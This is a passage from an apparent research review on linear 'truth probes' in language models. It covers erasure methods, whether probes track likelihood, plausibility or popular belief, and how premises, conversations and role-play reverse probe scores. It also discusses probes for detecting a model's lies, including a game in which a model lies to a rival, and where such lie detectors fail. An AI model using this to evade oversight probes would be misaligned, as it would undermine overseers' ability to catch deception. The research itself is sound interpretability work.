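To show that general and specific directions coexist, Ying and colleagues removed some of them and looked at what remained. Their first procedure, Stratified INLP, extends a method called iterative nullspace projection:

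1. Train a probe on all the domains together and record its direction.
2. Subtract from every activation its component along that direction, then train a new probe on what is left. Repeating this gives a series of perpendicular general directions.
3. Do the same for smaller groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth.
4. With all these directions removed, train probes on one domain at a time.

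The first five general directions worked well across the domains. Most of the directions from the last step worked in their own domain but performed close to chance elsewhere, which is good evidence that the model has domain-specific signals.

The series of general directions is harder to interpret, because a single truth feature can produce more than one direction. In the earlier example of four points, truth moved an activation by +1 or −1 along (1, 0), but the best classifier pointed along (0.8, −0.6). Removing that classifier's direction leaves only the position along (0.6, 0.8). The true points are then at 3.6 and −2.4, and the false ones at 2.4 and −3.6. This position separates true from false with an AUROC of 0.75, so a second probe would find a signal from the same feature.

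The second procedure, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), avoids this problem. Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced it in 2023. For a two-way label, it replaces each activation *x* with

*x*′ = *x* − δ [*w* · (*x* − μ)] / (*w* · δ)

where μ is the overall mean, δ is the mass-mean direction and *w* is the LDA direction. The method thus uses the classifier to decide how far to move each point, but moves it along the line between the two means. In the example, δ is (2, 0) and *w* points along (0.8, −0.6). The true points each move by −1 along (1, 0) and the false ones by +1. One true point and one false point then lie at (1.8, 2.4), and the other two at (−1.8, −2.4), so no classifier can separate them.

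In general, LEACE makes the average true and average false activations equal, which leaves a linear probe nothing to use. Ying and colleagues applied it to one kind of truth at a time and then trained new probes:

1. Choose one kind of truth and remove everything that linearly predicts its labels.
2. Apply the same change to the activations for all the other domains.
3. Train a new probe on each domain and test it on every domain.

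Probes for the erased domain fell to chance, as expected. Probes for the other domains still worked perfectly on their own domains, so those domains must have had truth information that the erased one lacked. These probes also transferred to some of the remaining domains but failed on others, which suggests that some directions are shared by several domains but not all.

Ying and colleagues then fitted a mathematical model of which groups of domains share directions. It gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains, such as those shared by ethical, definitional and logical truth. The model assumes that different directions contribute additively to a probe's performance, and it favours solutions with few groups. The groupings it found are a plausible summary of the results rather than a direct observation of shared features.

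### One shared direction or a blend

The joint probe could work on every domain without capturing one feature that they all share. Like t_G, it might only average unrelated directions. The best test is again to leave a domain out of the training data and check whether the probe works on it.

Tests of whether one truth direction works across topics and tasks have had mixed results. Azizian and colleagues' probes did much worse on a task left out of training. Ying and colleagues' probes for definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth had an AUROC of only 0.62 on sycophantic answers. Liu and colleagues, however, got good transfer after training on more than 40 datasets.

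A weak shared direction could explain all three results. Suppose the truth direction for each task consists of a shared part of length 0.3 and a part of length 1 that belongs to that task alone. The cosine between any two tasks' directions is then 0.09 / 1.09, or about 0.08, so they look almost orthogonal. The average of *n* such directions has a cosine with the shared part of

0.3 / √(0.09 + 1/*n*)

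This is 0.29 for one task, 0.59 for six and 0.88 for 40. Training on a few tasks may therefore miss a direction that training on many would recover. The recovered direction might still be of limited use, because a small shared part is easily lost among other variation in the activations.

However, a shared direction for statement truth cannot explain why the joint probe succeeds on the expectation-inverted set. If truth moved activations along the same direction with and without the instruction to be dishonest, a probe that scored true statements higher in the ordinary sets would also do so in the inverted set, where the labels are reversed. A probe can do well on both only if the instruction changes how a statement's truth affects the activations.

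The model may represent literal truth along a direction *u* and honesty, as the labels define it, along another direction *h*. A probe trained on ordinary statements would then point along *u* + *h*, while honest items in the inverted set would lie at *h* − *u*. Their score would be |*h*|² − |*u*|², which is close to zero if *u* and *h* are about equally long. This would explain the AUROC of about 0.55. But it predicts the same result for transfer in the opposite direction, where Ying and colleagues measured 0.28, so two directions are probably too few. They suspect a blend of several narrower directions, which would be useful for detecting falsehoods in familiar domains but unreliable when a model starts to lie in a new way.

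## Telling truth apart from likelihood, plausibility and popular belief

A direction that separates true from false statements on every topic may still represent some other property that accompanies truth on all those topics. The main candidates are likelihood, plausibility and popular belief, and all three are serious ones because language models learn by predicting text. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Deception* that predicting how a text will continue is a different goal from describing the world accurately. People write that Paris is in France far more often than that it is in Spain, so a model could learn to treat the two sentences differently without representing truth.

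Predicting text and telling the truth are conflicting goals where people often write falsehoods. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses 817 questions to test whether models repeat such falsehoods. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. It gave false but informative answers to 42%, and many of these matched popular misconceptions. GPT-3 is now very old, but developers still begin by training models to predict text.

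### Likelihood

To separate truth from likelihood, researchers need true statements to which the model assigns low probability and false ones to which it assigns high probability. Negated sentences provide both. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability this model assigns to it. The last column below estimates how well log-probability alone would separate true from false statements.

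| Set | Correlation with truth | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| `cities` | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| `sp_en_trans` | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| `neg_cities` | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| `neg_sp_en_trans` | −0.89 | 0.00 |

The estimates assume that there are equal numbers of true and false statements, and that the log-probabilities in each group are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. For a correlation *r*, the two group means are then *d* = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²) standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

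A near-perfect score on the affirmative sets is therefore no evidence that a probe detects truth rather than likelihood. The negated sets are a much better test, because a likelihood detector would get almost every statement in `neg_sp_en_trans` wrong. Probes trained on both `cities` and `neg_cities` classified that set almost perfectly. The probe trained on `cities` alone failed on `neg_cities` in the 70-billion-parameter model, which is expected if it had partly learned likelihood or close association.

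They also trained probes on likelihood directly. For a dataset called `likely`, they had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens and ended each one with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. One of the unlikely passages ends "I have installed python 3.7 together". Probes trained to distinguish the two kinds of ending were accurate on `sp_en_trans` but did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability are anti-correlated. Unfamiliar test sentences alone would have pushed accuracy towards chance. Accuracy below chance suggests that the probes had learned something about likelihood, rather than truth, that carried over to factual statements.

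This control covers only the likelihood of a single token at the end of a passage. Likelihood may also affect the model's answers, since adding the `likely` direction to the activations changed those answers surprisingly often.

*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) used the same set on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. It compared mass-mean probes trained on layer 12 activations with probes trained on "centroids", vectors that describe how the feed-forward part maps its input. The centroid probes transferred better from `likely` to the truth datasets, which the paper takes as evidence that centroids capture the act of outputting a true statement. A simpler explanation is that centroids are a better measure of likelihood, which already predicts truth in many affirmative sets. Ruling this out would require an improvement on sets like `neg_sp_en_trans`.

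### Plausibility and impossibility

Likelihood is a property of a text, while plausibility depends on what the text describes. A long sentence full of rare words can have a very low likelihood and still describe an ordinary event. *Shades of Zero* (2025) divides events into probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable. Warming soup on a stove is probable, warming it on a car engine is improbable, warming it with ice is impossible, and warming it with a Tuesday is inconceivable. People gave impossible and inconceivable events about the same likelihood, close to zero, yet could tell them apart.

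*Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found that language models represent categories of event plausibility. Vectors capturing the differences between these categories identified an event's category better than the models' output probabilities did. A truth probe could therefore pick up plausibility even if it ignores likelihood.

The shared statement sets only partly guard against this. "The city of Baghdad is in China" is false, but a reader who didn't know where Baghdad is might reject it just because the name doesn't sound Chinese. "The city of Baghdad is in Syria" would be a better test, since rejecting it requires knowing the right country. The most useful data would include both plausible falsehoods and surprising truths.

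Another approach uses statements that sound plausible but have no truth value. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) creates them with a program that learns which letters tend to follow one another in real names, then generates new names with the same patterns. The researchers remove any that match existing words or entities and pair the rest at random in the templates used for real facts. They can't guarantee that a name never appeared in a model's training data, so they treat the statements as designed to be unfamiliar rather than certain to be unseen.

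A truth probe that responded only to whether a sentence sounds like a reasonable fact should score these statements about as high as true ones. In tests by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, however, two-way probes classified some of the statements as true and others as false. The probes may have responded to the spelling of the names or to how unfamiliar they were, so this result doesn't show that plausibility was the cause.

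*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) helps separate these possibilities by adding statements about familiar fictional places, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Its city set includes 700 such statements, as well as statements about newly invented places. Neither describes the real world, but Bikini Bottom probably appears many times in a model's training data. The paper reports that familiarity is associated with the stability of a model's truth judgments, so experiments on truth should control for familiarity too.

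Unverifiable claims pose a different problem. "Julius Caesar sneezed on his tenth birthday" is quite plausible and either true or false, but nobody can check it. Marks and Tegmark list "verifiable" among the properties they couldn't distinguish from truth. One of their sources, a collection of common claims, included statements that people had labelled "neither". They kept only statements that people unanimously labelled true or unanimously labelled false, which gave cleaner labels but removed some of the statements that might have separated truth from verifiability.

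*Believe It or Not* (2025) also tested claims implanted by training. It implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes on layer 15 to tell true from false. The probes could still distinguish most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements, but not the most plausible ones. Perhaps a model represents a new claim as true more fully when the claim fits the rest of its knowledge. Or the probes may have been detecting implausibility rather than falsehood, which would also explain why they missed the plausible claims.

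Contradictions and paradoxes are at the other extreme, because they could not be true under any circumstances. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, studied them in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Lee started with 17 philosophical cases, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. Each case had three rewordings and one similar but coherent control, such as a square drawn inside a circle, for 85 prompts in total.

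Lee asked the model to label each statement coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and recorded activations just before it answered. The model chose the expected label 55.3% of the time and called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones. A linear probe separating coherent statements from the rest did better, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 0.79 at layer 18. Classifiers that used only the length or wording of the prompts reached at most 0.54. Lee kept all versions of a case together when splitting the data, so the probe could not succeed by recognising a reworded example. The result remained statistically significant after correction for the 35 depths tested.

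Lee calls the study exploratory. Every coherent statement was a control and every other statement was a target, a confound that the wording classifiers can't fully exclude. Lee distinguishes falsehood from contradiction because a false statement can be coherent, but his experiment had no class of ordinary falsehoods, so it can't show whether models represent the two differently. A direct test would compare "Paris is in France", "Paris is in Spain" and "Paris is in France and is not in France". The last two are both false, so a pure truth direction should give them similar scores, whereas a plausibility direction should give the contradiction a lower score.

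### Popular belief and misconceptions

Popular belief is the hardest alternative to exclude, because "true" and "widely believed" give the same labels for uncontroversial facts, however many of them a dataset contains. Adding a few misconceptions barely helps, because if they and their denials make up 2% of the statements, a perfect detector of popular belief still separates true from false with 98% accuracy. Showing that a probe transfers between statements about cities and statements about Spanish words doesn't help either, because truth and popular belief coincide in both. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) lists commonly held beliefs among the properties that a probe might identify instead of truth.

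A better test is to train a probe on uncontroversial facts and apply it to common misconceptions and their denials. Suppose a statement's score is

score = *c* + *aT* + *bB*

where *T* is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, *B* is +1 for statements most people believe and −1 for those most people reject, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. On ordinary facts *T* and *B* are equal, so true statements outscore false ones by 2(*a* + *b*). On misconceptions they are opposite, and the gap is 2(*a* − *b*). If the gaps are 3 and 1, then *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, meaning that the probe responds to both properties, but twice as strongly to truth. A pure truth probe would have the same gap on both kinds of statement, and a pure belief probe would reverse on misconceptions.

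Statements for this test are difficult to write well, partly because someone trying to write a false statement about a myth can easily write a true one by mistake. *Judging by the Cover* (2026), which is about removing superficial cues from truthfulness benchmarks, gives the example "No, the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon", which is true because it denies the myth. Also, most myths are affirmative and most corrections contain "not", so a probe might respond to the negation instead of the truth. Including negative myths would help, such as the false belief that lightning does not strike the same place twice, because the correction, that lightning can strike the same place twice, is affirmative.

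Researchers also need to measure popular belief separately from what people write. Most pages about whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon may exist to correct the myth, so the majority view in the training data could be the opposite of the majority view in a survey. A model may also have learned the myth itself. A probe that correctly reads what the model represents as true could then give the myth a high score, so the test should use misconceptions that the model reliably rejects when asked.

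### What people used to believe

Beliefs from the past avoid some of these difficulties, because a current model has usually learned both what people thought and why they were wrong. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses such beliefs in an experiment on role-play. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 "era-believed" and 120 "era-false" statements for 15 historical characters, among them Charles Darwin and a generic Athenian chronicler. All of these statements are false, but the character would probably have accepted the era-believed ones, as Darwin would have accepted that "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and would have rejected the era-false ones, which cover similar topics.

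A probe that separates falsehoods people once believed from falsehoods they rejected must use something other than present-day truth, since both kinds are false today. Sturgeon and colleagues trained such a probe, and it was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was almost exactly orthogonal to that of a truth probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements (cosine −0.003). Ordinary cosines can mislead, but the truth probe's scores are stronger evidence. Falsehoods people once believed scored no higher on the truth probe than those they rejected, averaging −1.10 and −0.97 respectively, while statements that are true and were accepted at the time averaged +0.41.

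The era-belief probe may have learned something narrower than belief. The instructions for era-believed statements asked for superseded theories and old medical errors, while those for era-false statements also asked for invented historical events. A probe could partly separate the two sets by telling superseded theories from invented events. This wouldn't undermine the truth probe's scores, which depend only on the statements being labelled correctly.

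A more serious limitation is that almost everyone who writes about the aether today says it doesn't exist, so a probe that detected what educated people now accept would also give these statements low scores. The experiment is good evidence that the truth probe doesn't track past belief, but it provides little evidence about whether the probe tracks present belief. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their truth probe may track likelihood or coherence.

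### Crossing truth with belief

A statement can be true or false, and people may or may not believe it. A complete test needs all four combinations, but most research on statement truth has used only true statements that people believe and false statements that they don't. The last column of the table shows how Sturgeon and colleagues covered all four by using what people believed in the past.

| Statement | Example for belief today | Use of present-day belief | Truth-probe result for past belief |
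|---|---|---|---|
| True, believed | Paris is in France. | the standard true statements | average score of +0.41 |
| True, not believed | Lightning can strike the same place twice. | missing from the standard sets, apart from stray items | 0.24 below true and believed, not significant |
| False, believed | The Great Wall is visible from the Moon. | missing from the standard sets, apart from stray items | average score of −1.10 |
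| False, not believed | Paris is in Spain. | the standard false statements | average score of −0.97 |

One of the stray items, "Contrary to popular belief, the platypuses are not venomous", is labelled "false" in the common-claims set that Marks and Tegmark used. TruthfulQA has many misconceptions, but Marks and Tegmark excluded its questions because they considered them intentionally misleading.

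The evidence that past belief affects the truth probe's scores is weakest for true statements that people rejected, such as the germ theory of disease before the 1850s. Without role-play, the probe scored these 0.24 lower than truths people accepted, with a *p*-value of 0.15 across the 15 characters. If that value comes from a paired *t*-test, as elsewhere in the paper, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.10 to 0.58. The actual difference could therefore be zero or more than a third of the gap between true and false statements. The two groups of statements were also not matched by topic, so even a clear difference might not have been due to belief.

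If these averages all come from the same layer, the formula above gives *a* ≈ 0.66 for truth and *b* ≈ 0.03 for past belief. The same calculation for present-day belief would need scores for common misconceptions and their corrections, but the standard statement sets contain too few of either.

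## How stories, premises and conversations change what is represented as true

"Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in Tolkien's novel, although neither Frodo nor the ring ever existed. Similarly, "Paris is in Italy" is false, but it follows from the premise "Suppose that Italy has annexed the whole of France." The same sentence can therefore have different truth values in the real world, in a story and under a premise, and the surrounding text often determines which one matters.

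Whether a probe's score should change with the context depends on what the probe is for. If the context includes the premise that Paris is in Italy, a probe for truth in the world should still score "Paris is in Italy" low, while a probe for truth given the premise should score it high. Neither score should change in response to irrelevant text, but both should change when the context provides relevant evidence about the world, such as a report that a bridge has closed.

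Well-known fiction is the easier case, since Ying and colleagues' probes worked on claims such as "Peter Pan can fly" even though the prompt presented them as facts. Premises and conversations are harder because the relevant information is in the prompt and may conflict with what the model learned in training.

### Premises and hypotheses

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten and colleagues measured how a premise changes a probe's score for a related hypothesis. They used LLaMA-2 7B and 13B and the base and post-trained versions of OLMo-7B, all of which are now old models.

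One of the two datasets describes pictures that the model cannot see. A prompt might state that the description "Four children are playing in some water" is correct, and then that "The children are wet" is correct or incorrect. Without the first description, the model has little basis for judging the second. The other dataset uses school science questions, which the model may be able to answer without the premises. For example, the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter help determine whether New York's shortest days come in December or June.

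The premise effect is the change in the hypothesis's probability, according to the probe, when an affirmed premise comes before it:

PE = *p*(H; Q⁺) − *p*(H)

It should be positive if the premise supports the hypothesis and negative if it contradicts it. Four error scores compare other changes with this effect. Suppose the hypothesis has a probability of 0.50 alone and 0.90 after a supporting premise, so that PE is 0.40:

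| Score | Text before the hypothesis | Formula | Probability in the example | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | a premise made of random letters | abs[*p*(H; random) − *p*(H)] / abs(PE) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| E2 | an unrelated premise | abs[*p*(H; unrelated) − *p*(H)] / abs(PE) | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| E3 | the original premise, marked "incorrect" | max{[*p*(H; Q⁻) − *p*(H)] / PE, 0} | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| E4 | the original premise, marked "incorrect" | abs[*p*(H; Q⁻) − *p*(H; Q⁺)] / abs(PE) | 0.60 | 0.75 |

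E3 and E4 reflect two incompatible ways to treat a premise marked "incorrect". If the model accepts what the prompt asserts, denying a supporting premise should not make the hypothesis more likely, so E3 should be zero. If the model relies on its own assessment of the premise, the marking should make no difference, so E4 should be zero. The two scores cannot both be zero, and they add up to 1 when the hypothesis's probability given the denied premise lies between its other two probabilities, as in the example.

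The probes responded strongly to relevant premises, even when their training prompts had contained none. These are the results for logistic regression on the science questions in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, at the most accurate layer for each kind of training:

| Training prompts | Hypothesis alone | After a supporting premise | After a contradicting premise | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
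| without premises | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| with premises | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

For the probe trained without premises, random letters changed the score by about as much as a real premise did. E1 ignores the direction of a change, so the letters could have raised some scores and lowered others without favouring either answer. The words "is correct" also appeared with the letters and may have had their own effect. Still, a probe for truth given a premise should hardly respond to such text, and including premises in the training prompts only halved the error.

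Schouten and colleagues found no layer at which the probes ignored the premises but still judged the hypotheses better than chance, so choosing a different layer would not give a probe for truth in the world either. Post-training may increase the influence of context. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the post-trained version's scores depended more on whether the prompt called a premise correct. The researchers suggest that post-training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own assessment.

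They also changed the representation of a premise without changing its text. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, they moved the activations at the premise's word "correct" and the following full stop towards "false" in layers 8 to 14. The probe's probability for hypotheses that the premise supported then fell, by about ten percentage points at most, and its probability for those the premise contradicted rose. If the added vector had simply carried over to later tokens, both kinds of hypothesis should have shifted the same way. The opposite shifts suggest that the model uses the premise's position along the direction when it evaluates the hypothesis. The effect was modest, though, and the experiment did not measure the model's answers.

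### How context rotates the truth vector

A probe's score can change because the activation moves along a fixed direction or because the direction itself changes. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied the direction in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model a claim, with or without a related passage, and told it to write either in support of the claim or against it. For each claim they took the activation just before the true response and subtracted the activation just before the false one. The angle between this "truth vector" with context, *v*_c, and without context, *v*_n, is

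θ = arccos[*v*_c · *v*_n / (|*v*_c| |*v*_n|)]

The two vectors were almost perpendicular in the early layers and became much more similar in the middle ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo, the angle between them began to fall around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. It then stayed level for most datasets, but rose again in three of the models when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. Passages that contradicted the model's knowledge consistently produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it.

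Context also tended to lengthen the vector, though not in every model. In the last layer of the Llama model, the squared length grew by an average factor of 1.34 with agreeing passages and 1.20 with contradictory ones. For Mistral-Nemo, the factors were 1.02 and 0.98. Relevant passages usually had a larger effect than random text. The difference appeared mainly in the angle for the two larger models and in the length for the two smaller ones.

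We can learn less about truth from these measurements than the name "truth vector" suggests, because swapping a claim's true and false labels would reverse both of its vectors and leave the angle and length ratio unchanged. The results therefore describe how context changes the difference between preparing to support a claim and preparing to oppose it, whichever response is true. They do not show that an ordinary truth probe must fail when the prompt includes a passage. Adarsh and colleagues note that the probes of Bao and colleagues, trained on plain factual statements, also worked on questions about a supplied passage.

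### Opposite day

A conversation can have a stronger effect than a single passage. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran their main experiments on Gemma 3 27B, a post-trained Google model. They wrote yes-no questions about the model's identity and about basic science, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", with equal numbers of correct "Yes" and "No" answers. They appended each question to a conversation, supplied both answers separately, and recorded the activation over "Yes" or "No". They labelled each answer by whether it was factually right, even if the model would not have given it.

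They trained a logistic regression probe on these activations and summarised its performance with a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)]

The sum runs over all the questions in a set. For a question *q*, *a*⁺ is the right answer, *a*⁻ is the wrong one, and φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability. If the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one −3, the question contributes 5. If the scores change to −1 and 1, it contributes −2. A negative total means the probe, on balance, scores wrong answers higher.

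The first test used "opposite day", a children's game in which people say the opposite of what they mean. In a short scripted conversation, the user announced opposite day and the model answered two questions wrongly, for instance by placing all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The probe, which was trained on questions with no prior conversation, separated right and wrong answers cleanly at the start. The separation shrank after the announcement and reversed once the wrong answers appeared. A probe for ethical judgments also reversed. Lampinen and colleagues saw the same pattern, with more noise, in Qwen3 14B.

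They suspected that the probe had learned to detect the expected answer rather than the true one. A post-trained model is normally expected to answer correctly, so the two are the same except in cases like the opposite-day game. They therefore trained a new probe on the questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, always using the real answers as labels. The resulting direction still distinguished true answers from false ones on opposite day, and they used it in later experiments.

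### Conversations that reverse one topic

The new direction still reversed during two other conversations. One was a published dialogue about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model gradually began to praise the spiritual power of chakras and finally described itself as a god. Lampinen and colleagues inserted these scripts, which Gemma had not written, as if they were its own earlier messages and tested it at successive points.

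By the end, the margin was negative for questions about the topic of the conversation, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No earlier text | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
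| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The chakras result is clearer evidence of a reversal than the consciousness result, because the consciousness labels rest on the disputable claim that the model has no experiences. The generic facts may also look more stable than they are, because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe classified generic questions after these conversations. But the contrast between topics appeared at every layer where the probe worked reliably, starting about a third of the way through the network.

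The reversal was similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of giving it someone else's script to read. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, perhaps because the smallest model follows long contexts less well.

Stories had much less effect. When the user asked for a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun and the model wrote one, the scores for related questions barely moved. A story in which a language model with the tested model's name becomes conscious moved them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversation about consciousness did.

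CCS, which trains a probe without truth labels, was less reliable than logistic regression. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 probes that correctly classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions with no preceding conversation. After a long conversation, many of these probes did worse than chance even on generic facts.

The effect of steering can also change during a conversation. The researchers fitted a direction at the token just before the answer to predict whether the right answer was "Yes". Adding it to Gemma's activations at the start of a conversation made "Yes" more likely, as intended. After the chakras conversation, the same addition made "No" more likely on questions about chakras. In the consciousness conversation, it still made "Yes" more likely, so an intervention that works in one long conversation may not work in another. Because this direction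 was fitted at a different token from the probe's, the experiment doesn't show that the probe's own direction influences answers.

### New evidence, a role or a misleading probe

There are at least three ways to explain such reversals. The model may treat the context as evidence and update what it represents as true. It may take up a role and represent what is right for that role. Or the probe may stop measuring truth because it has learned something that usually accompanies truth and no longer does. The explanations can overlap, but they make different predictions:

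| Test | Updating on evidence | Taking up a role | Misleading probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two speakers argue in turn | scores follow the balance of the arguments | scores follow the current speaker | scores follow the accompanying property, such as the expected answer |
| The claims appear in a story marked as fiction | little change | little change unless the model plays a character | little change if the expected answers stay the same |
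| The model leaves its role without receiving new evidence | the change persists | the change fades | the change fades if the expected answers return to normal |
| A new probe learns real-world truth across many conversations | it fails on claims the model now accepts | it works if the model still represents the facts separately | it works |

Lampinen and colleagues favour the role explanation, mainly because of an argument they staged between two copies of a language model about whether they were conscious. As Gemma processed the argument, the scores swung back and forth with each change of speaker. A model that was weighing evidence would be unlikely to change its assessment so completely with every message. In another test, they extended the chakras conversation with an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims, and the scores moved part of the way back. This is weaker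 evidence for a role, because a retraction would also give a model that was weighing evidence a reason to update. The small effect of stories is inconclusive too, since a story marked as fiction provides hardly any evidence about the real world.

Role-play alone doesn't always have this effect. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting a model to play a historical character changed what it said but barely affected its truth-probe scores. Their prompts described a character and a period, while in the chakras conversation the model had already made claims about the topic of the test questions. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained their probes on plain statements, while Lampinen and colleagues used replies to questions, where truth is easier to confuse with the expected answer.

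*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly this confusion can mislead. In its game, the prompt states a secret value of 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. With an ally, the true answer and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be measuring either. With a rival, they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the two answers must add up to 1.

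In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to play the game, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth in conversations with rivals. Equivalently, it detected the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 0.994. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 for truth on the same activations, so they still contained that information. However, this second probe had about twice as many training examples and may only have read a retained copy of the value stated in the prompt.

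Retraining the opposite-day probe applies the same remedy, but a probe that separates truth from the expected answer in one setting may not do so in others. Jayabahu applied a probe trained on both allies and rivals, unchanged, to a version of the game in which the model had to infer the value by comparing two quantities. The probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes trained on that version reached 1.000 by layer 24. The reversal in the chakras conversation could likewise have occurred because the probe failed to generalize, even though it had worked on opposite day.

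Updating is the simplest explanation for the premise experiments, where supported and contradicted hypotheses moved in opposite directions. A misleading probe best explains the opposite day result, because training on both settings removed the reversal. Role-playing fits the results from longer conversations better than updating does, but it is unclear whether the model keeps a separate representation of the facts while playing a role. To test this, a new probe could be trained on generic and topic-specific questions from many conversations, some of which reverse the model's answers and some of which don't, and then applied to a conversation on a new topic. Training the probe on the chakras conversation alone could not settle the question, because it might learn the reversed direction.

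## Whether the signal tracks the model's belief, the facts or a speaker's belief

A truth probe's score could follow the facts, the model's own belief, or the belief of a user or character in the text. The model's "belief" here means what it treats as true, whether or not that meets philosophical criteria for belief. All three agree on "Paris is in France", so a high score for that statement fits any of them. They differ when the model, the user or the character is wrong.

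| Case | Statement | Facts | Model's belief | Speaker's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has learned the wrong date for a battle | The battle took place on that date. | false | true | no speaker |
| A character hasn't noticed that someone replaced the oat milk with almond milk | The pitcher contains oat milk. | false | false | true |
| A user insists that Paris is in Spain | Paris is in Spain. | false | false, unless the user persuades the model | true |

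Whether the signal tracks the facts is the hardest case to study, because facts can affect the activations only through what the model has learned or read. If a model has only encountered the wrong date for an event, no probe can recover the right one. A probe that followed the facts even where the model answers wrongly would show that the model has correct information it doesn't use. Researchers can create the other two cases at will, so most of the evidence concerns them.

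### How a stated opinion can replace the truth

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) and two other methods that need no truth labels. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The altered prompts introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added to each review the sentence "Alice thinks it is positive" or its opposite, chosen at random. With these prompts, all three methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, but failed to predict the review's sentiment.

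The CCS loss cannot tell the two apart, because it is lowest whenever the probe gives one version of a prompt a probability of 1 and the other 0. Here one version ends in "positive" and the other in "negative". These are the ideal outputs of a probe for sentiment and a probe for Alice's opinion, with the "positive" version first:

| Review | Alice's opinion | Sentiment probe | Alice probe |
|---|---|---|---|
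| positive | positive | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| positive | negative | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| negative | positive | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| negative | negative | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes have a loss of zero in every row. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the same holds for any yes-no property *h* of the questions. If a probe outputs *h* for one version and 1 − *h* for the other, its loss is

[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0

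because *h* is either 0 or 1. They also proved that any probe, even an imperfect one, can be turned into a classifier for any other property without changing its loss. For example, changing a probe's outputs from 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8 reverses its answer but leaves the first term at 0.01. The second term does change in the original loss, so they used a symmetrical version of it.

These proofs show which features could give a low loss, but not whether a linear probe can find them in a real model. A probe that only detected the word "positive" in Alice's sentence would give both versions of a prompt the same score, so its loss would be high. To predict her opinion, the probe needs a signal that reverses when the last word changes, such as whether that word agrees with Alice. The model must therefore have already made this comparison. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may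 only detect whether two words match, which doesn't require the model to represent Alice's belief.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain by matching words. The prompt began with examples in which Alice identified the topics of texts. She answered correctly unless the topic was a company, in which case she always answered wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. She gave no opinion on the text being tested. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, still predicted her wrong answer for companies while remaining fairly accurate on other topics. The other two methods mostly gave the correct answer.

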